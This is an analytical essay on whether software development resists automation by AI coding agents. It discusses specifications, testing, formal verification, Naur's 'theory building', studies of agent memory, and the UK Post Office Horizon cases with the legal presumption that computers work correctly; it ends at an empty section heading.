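# Why software development may resist automation: correctness, understanding and explanation of AI-written code

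## The argument and the terms it uses

Software development means deciding what a program should do, writing it, checking it, and maintaining it for as long as people use it. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text and code that produce text and code on request, now write much of the code. Developers often use them as coding agents, which are LLMs set up to read files, run commands and tests, and change a program over many steps. In April 2026 the chief executive of Snap, the company behind Snapchat, said that AI generated 65% of its new code (Narayanan and Kapoor, *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, 2026).

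Writing code is only part of a software developer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper that found developers spend between 9% and 61% of their working time on it, depending on the study. In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers?*, Roychoudhury and Zeller (2025) estimate that at least half the effort goes into maintaining and understanding existing programs. Many researchers and practitioners think machines can't take over that work, or at least not all of it. They generally argue that someone has to know that a program is correct and why it does what it does, and that an LLM is too opaque to provide either kind of knowledge.

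### Four steps

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone must be able to establish that a program does what people need it to do.
2. When the program fails, or has to change, someone must be able to say why it behaves as it does.
3. Code from an LLM comes from a process that nobody can inspect.
4. So people who understand the code remain necessary.

This is a reconstruction, and the writers who defend the conclusion rely on different steps. Steps 1 and 2 are fairly safe for any program that matters. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because step 3 is about how the code was produced and step 4 is about the code itself. Code can be readable even when nobody can inspect the process that produced it, as is already the case with human programmers. The argument therefore needs a further premise that people need to know something about the code which they can't learn by reading or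 running it. It also needs the "someone" in steps 1 and 2 to be a person, because if a second agent could do the establishing and explaining, the argument would imply nothing about people.

### A discount for orders over 100

Suppose a shop owner asks for a program that takes 10% off orders "over 100". An agent writes a line that compares the order total with 100, and adds two tests to check that an order of 99 gets no discount and an order of 101 does. Both tests pass, but they would pass whether the line reads `total > 100` or `total >= 100`. An order of exactly 100 gets the discount only in the second version.

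The owner's request is a specification, a statement in ordinary language or logic of what a program is supposed to do. A program is correct if its behaviour matches its specification. "Over 100" literally excludes 100, so the version with `>` is correct. But if the poster in the shop window promises 10% off "when you spend 100", the program is correct but does the wrong thing, because the specification didn't express what the owner wanted. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap", and argues that AI makes this old problem worse because people now accept code they have barely looked at. Fred Brooks argued forty years ago, in an essay Narayanan and Kapoor recall, that better tools cannot remove the difficulty of specifying the right behaviour.

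A test suite is a collection of example inputs with expected results, run automatically against a program. It is good at exposing regressions, where something that worked before a change fails after it. If someone later rewrites the pricing code and orders of 101 lose their discount, the second test fails at once. But the two tests check only two order totals, and code can pass both while being wrong for others. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs that fit a handful of examples miss the intended rule. It used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. An LLM wrote its answers as programs, in some runs with an automated search to improve them. For 106 puzzles, this produced a program that reproduced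 every worked example. At most 68 of those puzzles were solved, so for at least 38, or 36%, a program fitted every example and still missed the intended rule. This figure is not an error rate for ordinary software, where a developer has a request in words and usually a lot of surrounding code to go on.

Formal verification goes further than testing because it gives a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification on every input the specification covers. For the shop, the specification might be that for every order total $t$ the discount is $0.1t$ if $t > 100$, and $0$ otherwise. A proof of this covers 99, 100, 101 and every other amount. But somebody had to choose $>$ over $\geq$ when writing the specification, and a proof that a program using $\geq$ meets a specification using $\geq$ would be just as valid. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make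 such proofs easy to produce, but accepts that the difficulty then moves to knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

Reading the line shows what happens at 100, but not whether anyone meant it to happen, because a `>` that the owner insisted on looks exactly like a `>` that the agent produced by default. The agent could have asked the owner. *ClarEval* (2026) is a benchmark that removes boundary conditions from task descriptions and checks whether agents ask about them before writing code. When an agent asks its simulated user about something outside the script, the user replies that there are no specific requirements and that the agent should follow standard practice, which is probably close to what many real shop owners would say.

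Someone could also ask the agent afterwards why it wrote `>`. According to *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026), assistants often explain what generated code does without explaining why it suits the project or which alternatives they considered. An answer that sounds right may also not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that describes the process that produced the output.

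Checking the answer against the model itself is hard because of the model's opacity, which means that people cannot follow its inner workings well enough to say why it gave an output. An LLM computes its output from a vast number of numerical weights set in training, and nobody can tell from those weights why it wrote a particular character of code. Still, the claim in step 3 that nobody can inspect the process is too strong. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reports that structures inside the model differ distinguishably between correct and incorrect code, which gives some indication of whether the code is right before anyone runs it. This would warn the shop owner that the code might be wrong, but it would not explain why the model wrote `>`.

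Finally, a customer who spends exactly 100 and pays full price may complain, and someone has to answer the complaint. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or organisation to explain a system's behaviour and bear the consequences. An LLM cannot carry that duty, and the ploeh blog's *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (2026) argues that its maker is unlikely to accept it, since the maker can reply that it never intended the system for use without human supervision. The duty would then fall to the shop or whoever built the program for it.

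How much this matters depends on the program. If a personal web page shows the wrong date, its owner can fix it or ignore it. A wrong discount means refunds and some annoyed customers. Flight-control software has much stricter requirements, and developers certify it under the aviation standard DO-178C. The standard has five levels, based on the worst effect a failure could have, from Level E (no effect on safety) to Level A (potentially catastrophic). At Level A, developers must trace requirements through to code and tests, and must show through tests that each condition in each decision can change the outcome on its own. The tests at 99 and 101 would meet that last requirement for the discount rule, which has only one condition. But the standard also requires reviewers to confirm that each requirement is unambiguous and testers to try values at the boundaries, which should expose the gap.

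### What "resist automation" can mean

Narayanan and Kapoor write that parts of software work "resist automation". People who use the phrase, or something like it, may be making any of three claims:

- Capability: agents cannot do the work.
- Understanding: agents can do the work, but people must still understand the result.
- Acceptance: agents can do the work, but institutions will not accept it without a person who answers for it.

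Progress in AI can refute the capability claim and leave the other two standing, so it matters which one a writer has in mind.

The best-known texts of 2024 and 2025 mostly make the capability claim, and they are now partly out of date. Eunsuk Kang and Mary Shaw argued in 2024 that AI would not devour software engineering. Roychoudhury and Zeller, who cite them, give a technical reason. They doubt that LLMs can reason about how a program runs, because LLMs learn mainly from program text. Every added line multiplies the ways a program can run, and the cause of a failure may lie anywhere in millions of lines. The two also point out that some of the problems involved are undecidable, meaning that no general procedure solves every case, but this limits human engineers just as much. The doubt about learning from text applies less to a coding agent, which can run the program and observe what happens.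 Roychoudhury and Zeller themselves say that LLMs would need analysis tools and observed runs.

Conrad Irwin's *Why LLMs Can't Really Build Software*, written in August 2025 for Zed, a company that makes a code editor, argues from practice. Irwin says that good engineers work in a loop: they form a mental model of the requirements, write code, form a mental model of what the code does, and then change the code or the requirements where the two models differ. He argues that LLMs cannot keep these models clear, so when a test fails they have to guess whether to fix the code or the test. If someone adds a test to the shop's program that expects a discount at exactly 100, and the test fails, only a person (or agent) who understands what the owner wants can tell whether the code or the test is wrong. Nielsen, in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything*, restates Irwin's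 contrast by saying that people revise their model of a problem until a solution appears, whereas users of LLMs keep adding information and hope it is enough.

Irwin limited the verdict to LLMs "for now". Zed's later post, *On Programming with Agents*, reports that more of the company's team has started using agents in daily work. This doesn't refute the earlier essay, which already called LLMs useful tools. But a claim about what models cannot do applies only to the models it describes, and today the record of how much work agents finish without help settles it.

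The understanding claim is harder to date. Its classic source is Peter Naur, who held that programmers carry a "theory" of their program, the knowledge that lets them explain, justify and modify it. Kohl and Carro (2026), in *When Code Becomes Abundant*, apply a similar idea to code that agents keep rewriting. They imagine a financial firm whose AI regenerates its risk software every week, until a fault costs the firm $50 million. The team can rebuild the program as it stood when the fault occurred, but it can't recover the instructions, constraints and human decisions that shaped it, because dozens of later versions have overwritten them. Kohl and Carro use the term "accountability collapse" for this erosion of the links between what people decided and what the system did.

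The firm is invented, so the story illustrates a danger without showing that it is common. As a remedy, Kohl and Carro propose that firms keep logs of intent alongside the code and appoint auditors to trace decisions from one version to the next. If good records are enough, step 2 does not require anyone to keep the whole program in their head.

Willison (2026) quotes a scene by the developer Florian Herrengt that is closer to ordinary working life. A team is trying for the fourth time to get an AI to fix the same bug. Someone asks the colleague who worked on the feature where its data comes from. The colleague doesn't know and asks Claude, Anthropic's model, and the two of them watch a long, confident answer scroll past with no idea whether any of it is true. Most developers will find this plausible, but the scene is persuasive because the AI fails to fix the bug. If the first attempt had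 worked, the team's ignorance would have done no harm that day, so a defender of the understanding claim has to show that such ignorance does harm even when agents are good at repairs.

Acceptance is partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if the technical barriers fall, societies can decide to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. This is one of several reasons they give, and the reasons are in some tension. They write that deciding what software to build and delivering it resist AI for reasons other than capability, but they also defend human accountability on the grounds that today's AI is too unreliable to ship critical code that nobody fully understands. Better AI would remove the reason based on unreliability, but not the reasons that don't depend on capability.

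Some developers already defend the norm firmly. In *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025), Simon Willison tells anyone who submits a pull request, a proposed change to a program that others check before merging it, to include evidence that it works, because that person, unlike a computer, can be held accountable. The law may also support the norm. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that existing legal frameworks assume that someone looked at the work. The article is about StrongDM, a company where three engineers built a system in which agents write the code and the tests and no person reviews either. At least one firm has therefore accepted this arrangement, though courts and customers may later object.

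A firm can also be accountable for software without understanding it. It can take responsibility for code that none of its staff could explain, and pay when the code fails. In *You Can't Open an LLM With a Screwdriver*, Feng, Damevski and colleagues (2026) draw on a single expert panel to distinguish access, the ability to produce software with AI, from control. Control includes answering for the software's consequences, but also knowing what one is building and judging whether it behaves as intended. They argue that AI spreads access widely but may leave control with fewer people than before.

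### The code is not the model

One objection to this argument is that people can read, run and test the code a model writes, even though the model itself is opaque. For example, anyone who wants to know what the shop's program does with an order for 100 can enter one.

The reply works well against one well-known version of step 3. Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security, argued in 2024 that responsible professionals should keep current AI out of serious applications (Boiten, in *Does current AI represent a dead end?*). Engineers manage large systems by understanding and checking the parts separately and then reasoning about how they fit together. A neural network has no parts that correspond to its functions, so engineers can test it only as a whole. The same input may also give different outputs, and retraining the network to remove one fault may introduce others elsewhere. These objections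 would all apply if the shop let an LLM decide every discount at the till. The case is different if an LLM writes a pricing program once and then plays no part in running it, because the program has parts that developers can test one by one. Boiten also allows current AI a role inside larger systems where people can reliably detect its errors, and a coding agent whose work goes through strict checks might qualify.

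Monperrus develops the reply in *Knowledge as Code* (2026). He compares speech, writing, LLM weights and code as ways of holding knowledge, using thirteen properties such as whether a reader can locate a piece of knowledge, correct it, and have a machine check it. Code meets all thirteen, while LLM weights fully meet three. An agent that writes a program therefore moves knowledge from a medium nobody can read into one that people and machines can check. Others would let people skip reading the code. If AI-written code comes with a proof, Kleppmann sees no more need to look at it than at a compiler's output, though Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) stresses that compilers translate faithfully while an LLM may return different code for the same request. *Djinnlang* (2026) proposes a compiler that contains an LLM and has other tools verify the LLM's output. In this design,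 people write and trust only the specification, and the code is disposable.

The reply weakens the argument, because an opaque model does not necessarily produce opaque code. But code that can be tested is not always tested. Of the 41 code repositories in Monperrus's own workspace that were written entirely by agents, 33 had no test suite. These were one researcher's prototypes, so the proportion may be quite different in industry, but he had given his agents standing instructions to write tests.

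Monperrus also concedes that reading has limits. A climate model runs through billions of steps, and nobody can follow them all, even though every line of its code is readable. Code can state any computation, but the goals and reasons behind a choice are not computations. He would put those in comments, which are notes that programmers write in ordinary language beside the code. A comment next to the discount rule, recording that the owner wants orders of exactly 100 left out, would answer the question that the two tests leave open, provided that someone really asked the owner, which running the program cannot show.

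## Naur's compiler case: what programmers know that documents do not carry

Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes two cases from experience. The first is about a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. This case is the best-known argument that people can't learn all they need to know about a program by reading and running it.

Naur describes a team, group A, that had written a compiler for a language, L, which worked very well. Group B had to write a compiler for a modest extension of L, to run on a different computer. It decided to start from A's compiler and signed a contract for A's support. Group A supplied the annotated program text, the full documentation and a lot of written discussion of the design, and agreed to give personal advice.

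B worked out how to add the extensions and sent its proposals to A for review. In several major cases, B had not used facilities already in the compiler's structure and had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity and power. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fit the existing structure. With their help, B got the compiler it wanted.

Other programmers in B's organisation later took over the compiler without guidance from A. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective.

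Tests might not have caught any of this. Naur points out that programmers can usually make a change in many correct ways, some of which fit the design while others work against it. The harm from a bad choice shows up later, when someone has to make the next change.

### What Naur means by a theory

Naur argues that A had a "theory" of the compiler that B could not get from the documents. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who applied it to much more than science. For Ryle, having a theory means being ready both to state it and to use it. His example in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is a housewife who measures a floor to find out whether a carpet will fit. Once she has a theory, she can lay the carpet and tell her husband why it has to go that way round.

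Naur lists three things that a programmer with the theory of a program can do. For the shop program with the 10% discount, they would look like this:

1. Relate the program to the world. The programmer can say which part of the code handles which part of the shop's business, and which parts of the business the program leaves out.
2. Justify the program. The programmer can say why the line reads `>` and not `>=`. Naur thinks such reasons always end in direct, intuitive judgement, because someone who cites a design rule still had to decide that the rule applied.
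3. Respond well to a demand for change. If the owner wants a discount for regular customers, the programmer can see whether the existing pricing rule can absorb it or whether it needs something new.

Group B fell short on the third. Much of Naur's case that nobody can write a theory down also rests on it. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Naur holds that people can't reduce this kind of resemblance to criteria, any more than they can say what makes two faces or two tunes alike. He concludes that no set of rules, and therefore no documentation, can contain the theory.

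The last step of Naur's argument is weaker than the others, because documents can contain examples as well as rules. Machines can also learn resemblances that nobody has put into words, as face-recognition software does from photographs. The argument therefore counts more against rule books than against a system that has learned from millions of programs.

Ryle gives Naur only partial support. He argues that a soldier doesn't become a shrewd general by accepting the right strategic principles, because he still has to judge how they apply. A further principle about applying principles would raise the same problem. Ryle also describes a boy who learns chess without hearing the rules, by watching other people's moves and noticing which of his own they allow. But Ryle thinks that someone who has a theory can deliver it in speech or in writing, and that an intelligent recipient comes to have it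 too. That is hard to reconcile with Naur's statement that the theory of a program "could not conceivably be expressed".

### The life and death of a program

Naur called a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results. People notice that it is dead only when they ask for a change and nobody can respond intelligently.

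Revival means a new team rebuilds the theory. Naur calls this "strictly impossible" from documentation alone, including the program text. New programmers need to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student needs a teacher. If the old team has gone, Naur would rather discard the program text and let the new team solve the problem from scratch. He expects this to cost no more than revival, and possibly less.

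His wording is confusing, because he also says that revival is costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. The two statements are compatible if he means that programmers can't recover the original theory but can build a workable new theory of the same program, though doing so is costly.

### Unwritten or unwritable?

Naur reports that A's documents discussed at length the facilities that B overlooked, which counts against the obvious objection that the documents were poor. In *Holding A Theory*, a blog essay on Naur's paper, codepoetics infers that B had the information but didn't know which parts mattered for the task. The essay suggests that better-organised documents could have led B to the right places.

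The story also contains some evidence against Naur. A gave its advice in words, or at least in a form B could follow, so A could express the relevant knowledge once it knew what B wanted to do. But A could hardly have written down in advance the right response to every extension anyone might request. The case supports the weaker claim that documents written before someone requests a change may not show a newcomer what matters for that change.

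The compiler case is also only an anecdote. Naur describes B as highly motivated but doesn't say how experienced either group was, and A's members judged B's proposals. Ten years of changes by many programmers might have spoiled the compiler even if A's theory had been passed on. Naur's second case, a 200,000-line system for monitoring industrial production, supports the same view. Fault-finders who had worked on the system since its design easily solved problems that other programmers regularly failed to solve, despite having the documentation and full guidance. But the fault-finders also had years more practice, so we can't tell from this case whether what they knew could have been written down. Naur complains that nobody has properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he offers no such test of his own view.

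Some people who work on tools for agents take the opposite position. Monperrus says the theory has to live mainly in the code, because coding agents retain nothing between sessions. This is a good reason to want the theory in the code, but it doesn't show that code can hold it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) presents a programming language built on the view that well-written prose can convey a program's theory. *What Is Code?* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, is more cautious. It says that people and LLMs can both reason with the concepts in well-designed code, but that developers find those concepts by writing and reshaping code, and that reviewing generated code is not enough to find them.

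### Goedecke and Hartikainen on abandoned code

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, says in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* that large companies routinely work on programs whose authors have left. If Naur is right about revival, they should struggle to do so. Goedecke has taken over abandoned codebases himself. He starts by understanding one path through the program from end to end, then works outwards with careful changes.

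He also rejects the advice to start afresh. A large system with users contains thousands of odd cases, and even a team that knows the system well could not reproduce them all. Successful rewrites replace one small piece at a time, so they depend on people who can change the old system. Goedecke accepts that Naur may have had smaller programs in mind. GCC, a widely used compiler, grew from about 100,000 lines in 1987 to more than 14 million in 2015.

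In systems of that size, according to Goedecke, everyone works with a partly wrong theory, and a good engineer makes an educated guess and deals with the consequences. He treats understanding as one value among several, which a company may trade for speed or legal compliance. But his case against Naur relies on a spliced quotation. The quotation uses an added "therefore" to join "strictly impossible" to the advice about discarding the program, and omits Naur's intervening remarks about revival being costly and producing a different theory.

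Jani Hartikainen replied in August with *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026). Hartikainen agrees that programmers can learn a codebase they have never seen, but denies that this recovers its theory, because the original programmers' thinking isn't in the code. On this reading Naur is right, but much less follows from his view. A company needs someone who can make the next change well, and a new theory may be good enough for that even if the original one is lost. The advice to rewrite is a claim about cost and quality, and Goedecke's objection to it holds for large systems. Hartikainen accepts that full rewrites are often impractical and suggests applying Naur's principles to components or modules instead.

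Hartikainen's other, stronger criticism is that Goedecke writes about a theory of the codebase, whereas Naur meant a theory of the program, which includes why the program needs a certain library, who it must serve and what a colleague said in a chat about a feature. An engineer who writes hacky code to meet a deadline hasn't given up the theory, because knowing about the hack is now part of it. Goedecke later answered that "keep the theory simple" is still a value, and that engineers trade away some of that simplicity whenever they add a feature.

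The two now agree on most of what matters for automation. Neither expects anyone to understand all of a very large system, so "someone must be able to say why it behaves as it does" can't require one person to know all of it. Agents, like people, should be judged by whether they understand enough to make the change in front of them.

### An agent that starts from nothing each time

Naur thought that only people could have the theory of a program. Dave (2025) applies this to LLMs in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*. In Dave's view, LLMs take in the text that theory building leaves behind but never build a theory themselves, so an LLM that answers questions about a program only seems to have a theory of it.

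Ryle doesn't help this argument much. He would judge whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye through skill or luck by looking at the soldier's other shots, corrections and advice to a neighbour. He denied that there was a further, hidden performance to look for. By that standard, whether an agent has a theory depends on how well it explains, corrects and adapts over many tasks. An agent that runs a program, sees it fail and revises its guess is also doing some of what Dave has in mind.

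Goedecke, in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, thinks that this work is plain to see in agents' logs, which are full of guesses about how a system works and attempts to check them. He leaves open whether agents can do it for any program, however strange. He also rejects about 80% of what his own agents produce because it doesn't fit his theory of the system, and only about 10% ends up in a pull request. (He accepts that developers who use agents form a less detailed theory themselves, which may add to their cognitive debt, the gap between what they understand and what their work requires.)

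Research on the models gives Goedecke some support. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that simple statistical probes can read properties of the current program, and of versions the agent has not yet written, from a model's internal states. Sapunov (2026), in *Theory of Code Space*, asked agents to map the links between files in small artificial codebases, with a budget of 20 actions each. The best model found about 60% of the links, and about 78% of the links it reported were correct. Another model failed to retain components it had already found. These preliminary results are for models from early 2026, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

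Goedecke worries mainly that an agent loses its theory when the session ends and has to build a new one from scratch. This is less generally true now. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, lists five that keep some memory between sessions and five that treat every task as new. An agent of the second kind is in B's position on every task, with the documents but without A. It has an advantage over B, though, because it can reread all the documentation for each task if the documentation fits into its input.

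Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Stratum*, measured how far rereading can replace memory. They took eight real bugs from two small Python projects. One agent investigated each bug and left notes. A smaller model, with no memory of that work, then had to name the file that caused the bug:

| What the second model had | Correct file named | Median input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Text search of the project | 6 of 24 trials | 197,000 |
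| Text search and the first agent's notes | 21 of 24 trials | 43,000 |
| The whole project in its input | 14 of 16 trials | 164,000 |

On these projects, reading everything worked as often as having notes but cost almost four times as much. It also won't work for a program that is too big to read at once. Django, a popular framework for building websites, contains 6.2 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That is about six times what the largest commercial models could take in when the paper appeared. The test also favored the notes, because they described the same bug that the second model had to find, whereas Naur was concerned with demands that nobody had made before.

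Some knowledge about a program isn't in its code. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test with two login modules that worked the same way. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code showed which. Agents with no record from an earlier session could not tell which to use, so they guessed, and they picked the wrong one in all five runs. This happened with both a leading model and a small one. When an earlier session had recorded the team's decision, both models chose correctly every time.

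The login test illustrates Naur's point that program text can leave out the reason for a choice. But a short note fixed the problem, so this part of the theory could be written down and just hadn't been. The compiler case is harder, because B already had the relevant documents and didn't see what mattered in them. Neither experiment tests that kind of judgement. A closer test would give agents a well-documented program and ask for an extension that its original programmers had not foreseen. Those programmers would then judge whether the result used the existing structure or worked around it with patches.

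Until someone runs such a test, notes are the most promising answer to Naur, but they have weaknesses. Sehgal and colleagues warn that one wrong note can mislead every later session. The reason an agent records for a choice may not be the real one. In the login test, the note could help only because the team had made a decision and someone had passed it on.

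## The Post Office Horizon cases and who must prove that software was wrong

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office. People wrote its code, and branches began using it in late 1999, long before LLMs could write useful code. When its figures were wrong, the people who ran the branches asked why, and for years many of them got no answer or a false one. Courts convicted hundreds of them based on those figures. The case shows the importance of step 2 of the argument, which says that someone must be able to explain why a program behaves as it does.

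### From shortfall to conviction

Subpostmasters run most British post offices under contract. Horizon recorded the sales, payments and cash deliveries at their counters and worked out how much cash and stock each branch should hold. At the end of a trading period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall, and it prosecuted many of those it suspected of taking the money or hiding the loss.

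More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In May 2024, Parliament passed an Act quashing such convictions.

By then a civil court had examined the software. About 550 former subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which insisted that Horizon was robust. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser ruled for them in the High Court. The Law Gazette reported his remark that the Post Office's denials amounted to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, several of which could not have affected branch accounts. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), who represented the subpostmasters, summarise the court's findings in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*. They write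 that Horizon was "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and more robust later.

Horizon's calculations were simple, mostly adding and subtracting, but its size made it complex. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) mentions about 6 million transactions a day and more than 100,000 documents describing the system.

### How £8,000 became £32,000

The Dalmellington fault takes its name from the branch where it came to light in October 2015. Some subpostmasters also serve remote places for a few hours a week, from a van or a village hall, and send cash there from their main branch. The cash travels in a pouch with its own barcode. The High Court describes what went wrong, which comes down to this:

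1. Horizon logs the subpostmaster out. The script that does this fails to close an earlier script properly, so the earlier one stays on a list of unfinished tasks.
2. The subpostmaster logs back in and transfers £8,000 to the outreach branch. Horizon records the transfer and prints a receipt.
3. The delivery screen should now close, but it stays open and the enter key still works.
4. The subpostmaster presses enter. The program checks whether the list of unfinished tasks is empty. Because the old script is still on it, the program runs the last part of the transfer again, recording another £8,000 and printing another receipt.

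At Dalmellington the subpostmaster pressed enter three more times, and Horizon recorded £32,000. That was £24,000 more than the cash that had moved.

Fujitsu opened a record of the problem on 13 October. A week later, Wicks (2015) reported in an internal email that developers had written a fix, which still needed testing. Wicks suggested telling subpostmasters in the meantime not to press enter several times. The fix reached branches in January 2016.

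Once engineers looked for the fault, they found and repaired it in about a week, but it had been there since 2010. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 possible occurrences, 65 of them in the first year. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of these at the time, and the court found no evidence that any subpostmaster had to pay for the error in the end. The judge was troubled that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had realised before late 2015 that a software fault had made all these corrections necessary.

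The Post Office's barrister suggested that an outsider could not tell this fault from a subpostmaster accidentally recording a delivery twice. The judge thought this helped the subpostmasters' case, because a subpostmaster who had made no mistake would have left the same record as one who had.

A similar fault from August 2010 was even easier to explain. Horizon was supposed to stop two counters from accepting the same pouch by checking whether anyone had already recorded it. In one place, a programmer had called the pouch's number `pouchBarcode`, while the rest of the program called it `pouchId`, so the lookup always came back empty and every pouch seemed new. According to Fujitsu's log for 18 August, Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer, thought a double recording should be impossible. In Naur's terms, Jenkins had a good theory of the program, but one line of the code didn't fit it. Fujitsu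 identified the wrong name in the next day's entry, and the repair was to change it.

Engineers with access to this code could trace a wrong total to a particular script or name, so none of it was opaque in the way an LLM is. Subpostmasters had no such access and depended on Fujitsu and the Post Office to investigate and tell them what they found.

### What the engineers knew and the branches did not

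They were often not told. Another fault, Callendar Square, could make cash transfers within a branch fail to show up, so that staff entered them twice. In January 2006 a subpostmaster complained that the system was at fault after a loss of about £43,000 appeared and then vanished. Horizon's support staff replied that they could find no problem. A few weeks later Anne Chambers, a Fujitsu support engineer, wrote in an email that the problem had been "around for years" and affected several sites in most weeks. The judgment, which the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published among its evidence, quotes her email.

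Chambers also compiled a spreadsheet of 30 affected branches, 19 of which had mismatches in their accounts. In January 2019 the Post Office's solicitors were still telling the claimants that the fault was known to have affected just one branch. The claimants received the spreadsheet the following month, seven working days before the trial.

The fault also came up in the prosecution of Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch. A court convicted her in 2010 after Jenkins gave expert evidence for the Post Office, but the Court of Appeal has since quashed the conviction. In an email in March 2010, Jenkins had concluded that the Callendar Square fault was irrelevant to West Byfleet, partly on the grounds that a software release had fixed it in 2006. Mr Justice Fraser later found that its effects had continued until 2010. The 2019 trial concerned Horizon in general and didn't settle what had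 caused the shortfall at West Byfleet, but a jury weighing Horizon's figures would have wanted to know how long the fault had lasted and how many branches it had affected.

A third fault affected about 40 branches, making losses disappear from the branch's screen while they stayed in the Post Office's central accounts. Fujitsu and Post Office staff met about it in 2010, and the notes of the meeting record that nobody had told the branches. The notes also list the risks of the fault becoming widely known, including that it "could provide branches ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". The judge called the notes a most disturbing document.

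Sometimes Fujitsu couldn't explain a branch's losses. In 2013 a subpostmaster reported losses that jumped from £2,000 to £4,000 and once reached £8,000. Post Office auditors visited and ruled out user error. Chambers investigated, wrote that she couldn't tell why the figures disagreed, and told the branch to look into it. She then closed the record as "no fault in product" and listed the user as the cause. The High Court found that Fujitsu routinely blamed users in this way "because they could not explain what had occurred".

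This last case is the closest to the worry about AI-written code, since nobody could explain why the program behaved as it did. But an unexplained discrepancy is only a reason to keep investigating. The harm came about because Fujitsu staff recorded discrepancies they couldn't explain as user errors.

### Why the accused had to prove the fault

English law made that habit more dangerous. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had once put the burden of proof on whoever relied on a computer's output. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), that party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output.

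In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. Its report relied on the view that most computer errors either show up at once or come from someone typing in wrong data. The Dalmellington bug is a counterexample, because it went unrecognised for five years and only looked like a typing error. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

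The accused can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have malfunctioned, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working. In theory the accused needs to show little, and the prosecution still has to prove guilt, but a subpostmaster had only a screen, some receipts and a shortfall. The evidence that could raise a doubt was in Fujitsu's fault records, and a defendant who didn't know about them could hardly ask for the right ones. Even the 550 claimants in the civil case, with a full legal team, got the Callendar Square spreadsheet only at the last moment. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Baroness Chakrabarti told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the criminal burden of proof in some cases.

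The presumption applies regardless of who wrote the software or whether anyone understands it. A prosecutor could rely on an accounting program written entirely by agents without calling a witness who had ever read the code. Stanford Law School's point that legal frameworks assume someone looked at the work therefore needs a qualification, because in this area English law lets a court treat the output as reliable even if nobody looked.

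The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. In its paper, it concedes that, put simply, the rule means "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. But it is wary of restoring section 69 unchanged, because text messages, emails and social media posts might all now count as computer documents, and prosecutors would have to show that the machines behind them were working properly. It would limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI output, and exclude what a device merely captures. That distinction is hard to draw, since a breathalyser has to calculate its readings, yet the government treats them as captured.

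There are few results so far. On its page, the ministry still promises a summary of the responses "in due course". In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, which the campaign group JUSTICE supported in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), but she withdrew it after the minister hinted at another way forward. By the next debate, on 10 March, peers expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament, one peer complained that this would leave the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make their case without access to the system that produced the evidence.

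Her question would be just as pressing under section 69, because a change in the burden of proof helps only if prosecutors also make proper disclosure. The Post Office would have had to show that Horizon worked, and it could have called a Fujitsu witness to say so. The defence could then have cross-examined that witness. This would have helped, but the defence would have needed the fault records to know what to ask. Prosecutors already had a duty to hand over material that might undermine their case. In its *Approved Judgement between Roger Allen and Others and Post Office Limited CPS*, the Court of Appeal said that the Post Office had known of serious issues with Horizon's reliability, failed to make proper disclosure, and asserted that the system was robust.

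### The European rule for defective software

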